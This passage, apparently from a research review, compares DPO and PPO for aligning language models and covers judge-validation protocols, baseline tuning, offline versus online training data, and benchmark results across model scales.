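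The validation protocol proposed by Norman and colleagues has five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure alongside the agreement rate, to guard against agreement by chance.
2. Run each comparison in both orders, to measure position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses turned off, to measure random variation.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers, because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.
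5. If the judge's reliability across runs is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

This protocol tests the judge, whereas the reporting list above concerns a particular result. Public benchmarks already supply the human labels and correct answers, so the protocol can cheaply rule out bad judges before anyone pays for new labels. Its third and fourth steps can also reveal weaknesses that a single evaluation might miss.

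However, none of the five steps measures whether the judge favours one of the systems in the comparison. The protocol also doesn't require a confidence interval on the win rate or more than one training run. A researcher could use it to choose a judge, but would still need people to compare the summaries from DPO and PPO to show which method people prefer.

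## Did the ranking of DPO above PPO hold up?

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO was at least as effective as existing methods, including PPO, at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering users, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In later comparisons, PPO or a related method usually did better on programming and mathematics, and slightly better on dialogue. The result for summaries has held up better. The ranking seems to have changed mostly because the PPO baselines in 2023 were weak and DPO learned from fixed data, and less because GPT-4 made mistakes.

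### The PPO baselines of 2023

The evidence was uneven across the three tasks. On summaries, DPO and PPO started from the same model, and people preferred DPO's output. On dialogue, the only PPO model was a public one, apparently built on a Pythia model with about 6 billion parameters. It did no better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B, so it is poor evidence of what PPO can do.

Best-of-128 sampling replaced PPO in the comparison because it optimises the same reward. But in AlpacaFarm, people preferred a PPO model to best-of-1024 sampling, so DPO's good result against best-of-128 doesn't show that it would have matched a working PPO model.

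In the sentiment test, PPO fell short of DPO even with the true reward, which other settings might have fixed.

### Better-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why products such as ChatGPT used PPO when DPO did better in academic tests. They added three changes to a basic version of PPO, one after another:

| Training | Dialogue, reward score | Programming problems solved |
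|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The dialogue model was Llama 2 7B, scored by a reward model that was not used in training. The programming model was Code Llama 34B. It had five attempts at each introductory problem in the APPS benchmark, and its programs were run against test cases.

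Advantage normalisation rescales the estimates of how much better or worse each answer was than expected, which keeps updates similar in size. Larger batches average each update over more answers. With a moving reference model, the KL penalty compares the policy with a slowly updated copy of itself instead of the starting model.

On programming, basic PPO cut the starting model's success rate by more than half, but PPO with the three changes raised it. A researcher who tested only the basic version would have concluded that PPO was harmful. On dialogue, even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611.

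The moving reference model also lets the policy drift further from the starting model without a growing penalty. Some of the gain may therefore come from this weaker constraint, and the extra drift would count against PPO on a reward-KL frontier. However, the moving reference model accounts for only 0.002 of the dialogue score.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare dialogue answers from PPO and DPO, using the same Helpful and Harmless dataset as the DPO paper. PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. If ties count as half a win, PPO's win rate is 56%. That lead would be statistically significant with about 190 prompts. The two methods did almost equally well against the dataset's preferred responses. PPO won 57% of those comparisons and lost 22%, while DPO won 55% and lost 24%.

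The evidence for this advantage in dialogue comes from GPT-4 and a reward model, with no human raters. The reward score may overstate PPO's performance because PPO was trained to maximize the score from another, possibly similar, reward model.

The programming results don't have this weakness, because they were scored with test cases. With the 34-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 44.4% of the introductory problems. An iterative version of DPO solved 34.2%, which was less than the supervised model solved. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO (29.4%) was no better than supervised fine-tuning (30.0%) but better than iterative DPO (20.9%).

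On the harder CodeContests benchmark, PPO solved 22.4% of problems, the supervised model 15.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. This looks like a failed run, much like the public PPO model in the DPO paper, and different settings might have fixed it.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a more even comparison. They searched for good settings for both methods and trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with each method on the same five preference datasets. Eleven benchmarks gave these average differences:

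| Category | PPO minus DPO, in points | How the benchmarks check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | running the programs |
| Safety | +2.3 | a toxicity classifier and GPT-4 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | known answers |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | an LLM judge and a program |
| Factuality | −0.1 | known answers |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | trained classifiers |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. The choice of dataset made a much larger difference, with DPO's average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0.

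PPO's advantage in coding also appeared on every dataset. Its advantage in safety came almost entirely from training on Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. DPO's lead in truthfulness was also inconsistent, since PPO was 2.2 points ahead on UltraFeedback, the best dataset.

The two measures of instruction following seem to favour different methods. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, PPO scored an average of 3.4 points higher than DPO. The overall instruction-following score was nearly the same for both methods, which suggests that PPO scored lower on IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as a minimum number of words.

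### Fixed answers or new ones?

PPO trains on new answers from the current model, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so a comparison between them reflects differences in data as well as in algorithm.

Xu and colleagues show why fixed data can cause trouble. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of one half each and never writes C. The dataset has a single pair, in which A beats B. If a and b are the tuned policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

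ln[1 + (b/a)^β]

The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. So a policy that always writes A has the same loss as one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO can't produce the second policy, because its KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

Real language models give every answer some probability. If the reference policy wrote C once in a million times, the second policy would diverge from it by about 12 nats. DPO's objective would penalise that divergence, but the loss on this one pair does not. The example shows that such a policy is possible, not that training will find it. However, in a small experiment with eight possible answers per prompt, the probability of an answer that was not in the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23 under DPO.

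A larger experiment on safety points the same way. Xu and colleagues started from a Llama 2 model that had learned from general instructions, then trained it on preference pairs from a different source. DPO's answers were safe 55.4% of the time and PPO's 99.5%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers first raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. When the model wrote new answers for each round of DPO and a reward model labelled them, the figure reached 99.9%, although the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. (Learned evaluation models supplied all these scores.)

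In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the training data from that of the algorithm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary DPO, online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO makes new preference pairs from the current model's answers at every step. GRPO, a relative of PPO, scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

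| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, correct answers | 53.7% | 58.7% | 58.1% |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 53.2% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | 38.3% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 39.4 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

Ordinary DPO came last on every measure, but online DPO did about as well as GRPO, so DPO's loss function was not the main problem here. The model also didn't need to write new pairs at every step. DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 when the model that wrote the answers was updated only every 100 steps.

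The order of online DPO and GRPO is less certain. They were nearly tied on Math500. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored higher with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and GRPO scored higher with GPT-4o. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap under either judge, so a researcher who used only one could have reported a clear winner.

### Equal tuning and different scales

DPO ranked above PPO in the most extensive recent comparison. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on the DPO paper's two realistic tasks, Reddit summaries and helpful and harmless dialogue. Every algorithm had the same computing budget and a search over three values for each of three settings. The top group included DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, but not PPO.

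This is evidence that careless tuning is not the whole explanation. However, the search did not include PPO's batch size, which had greatly affected programming results in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. The DPO version was also online, meaning it collected new preferences during training, so the result doesn't support the original method, which uses a fixed dataset.

The win rates are imprecise too. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each tuned 2-billion-parameter model with its supervised starting point on 200 prompts, and was right about 70% of the time. Random errors at that rate shrink differences between win rates by more than half. Each win rate also has a margin of error of about 7 points. Spangher and colleagues also used reward scores and ROUGE, which broadly agreed with the win rates but have weaknesses too.

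Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on models of different sizes, mainly using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO solved 34.0% of the problems and a version of GRPO solved 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, GRPO solved 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

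Li did not train GRPO on the larger models, so the study can't show whether its lead would last. But other rankings did change with scale. Supervised fine-tuning beat DPO by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and lost to it by 7 at 7 billion. (The largest models also used a cheaper form of fine-tuning, though a check at 3 billion parameters suggested that this mattered little.)

Test scores can mislead even when the correct answers are known. The untuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the grading program required a particular format and 62.9% when it accepted others. A method can therefore gain many points by teaching the model to format its answers, without making it better at mathematics.

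### Weak baseline, different task or faulty measure?

The best explanation for the changed dialogue result is a weak baseline, since the DPO paper had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. When PPO worked properly on the same dataset, GPT-4 preferred its responses to DPO's. The starting model also changed from Pythia to Llama 2, so tuning was not the only difference between the two experiments.

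For programming, the task and the data seem at least as important. Test cases give PPO an almost perfectly accurate reward for each program the model writes, while ordinary DPO learns from programs in a fixed dataset. Iterative DPO also used the test cases but still did worse than PPO, so new data alone did not close the gap.

These reversals can be explained without assuming a faulty measure. GPT-4 preferred DPO on summaries and PPO on dialogue, so it didn't consistently prefer either method, and the programming results don't depend on a judge. Judge error matters more when the results are close, as they are between online DPO and GRPO.

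None of these later comparisons used human raters to decide between the methods, so the reversal in dialogue has no direct evidence from people. In summarization, human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, and the only later comparison to repeat that task also ranked DPO above PPO, though it used an online version of DPO.

The sentiment test predicted poorly how the methods would rank on harder tasks. It left out the mismatch between the policy and the training texts that later hurt DPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites the DPO paper as evidence that PPO performs worse, but the sentiment result supports that claim only for the versions of PPO tested, under the test's favourable conditions.

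Win rates predicted DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning better than they predicted its rank against PPO. In the dialogue test by Xu and colleagues, DPO beat the supervised model on 53% of prompts and lost on 16%. But win rates did not reliably predict accuracy. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat requests alone, its Arena-Hard score rose from 27.8 to 50.4 while its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training could keep improving AlpacaEval results while scores on GSM8K and IFEval fell.

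### The case for DPO

The original claim was partly that DPO takes less effort than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO's β for the summaries, so they argued that the results might understate how well DPO can perform. PPO's collapse on programming with small batches supports their complaint that PPO is hard to use. A researcher who can do only one or two training runs might well get a better model from DPO, even if PPO would do better after extensive tuning.

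DPO also needs less computing power, partly because it doesn't have to generate new answers during training, which is slow. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that PPO needs significantly more, although they did not measure the difference. Many developers would reasonably prefer to spend money on better preference data than on PPO's average gain of 0.7 points.

Developers still differ on whether to use DPO or reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO on about 21,000 pairs to train a research agent, because reinforcement learning with newly generated attempts would be expensive. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a general assistant. It takes only the prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, not the human preference labels, and has a reward model score new answers.
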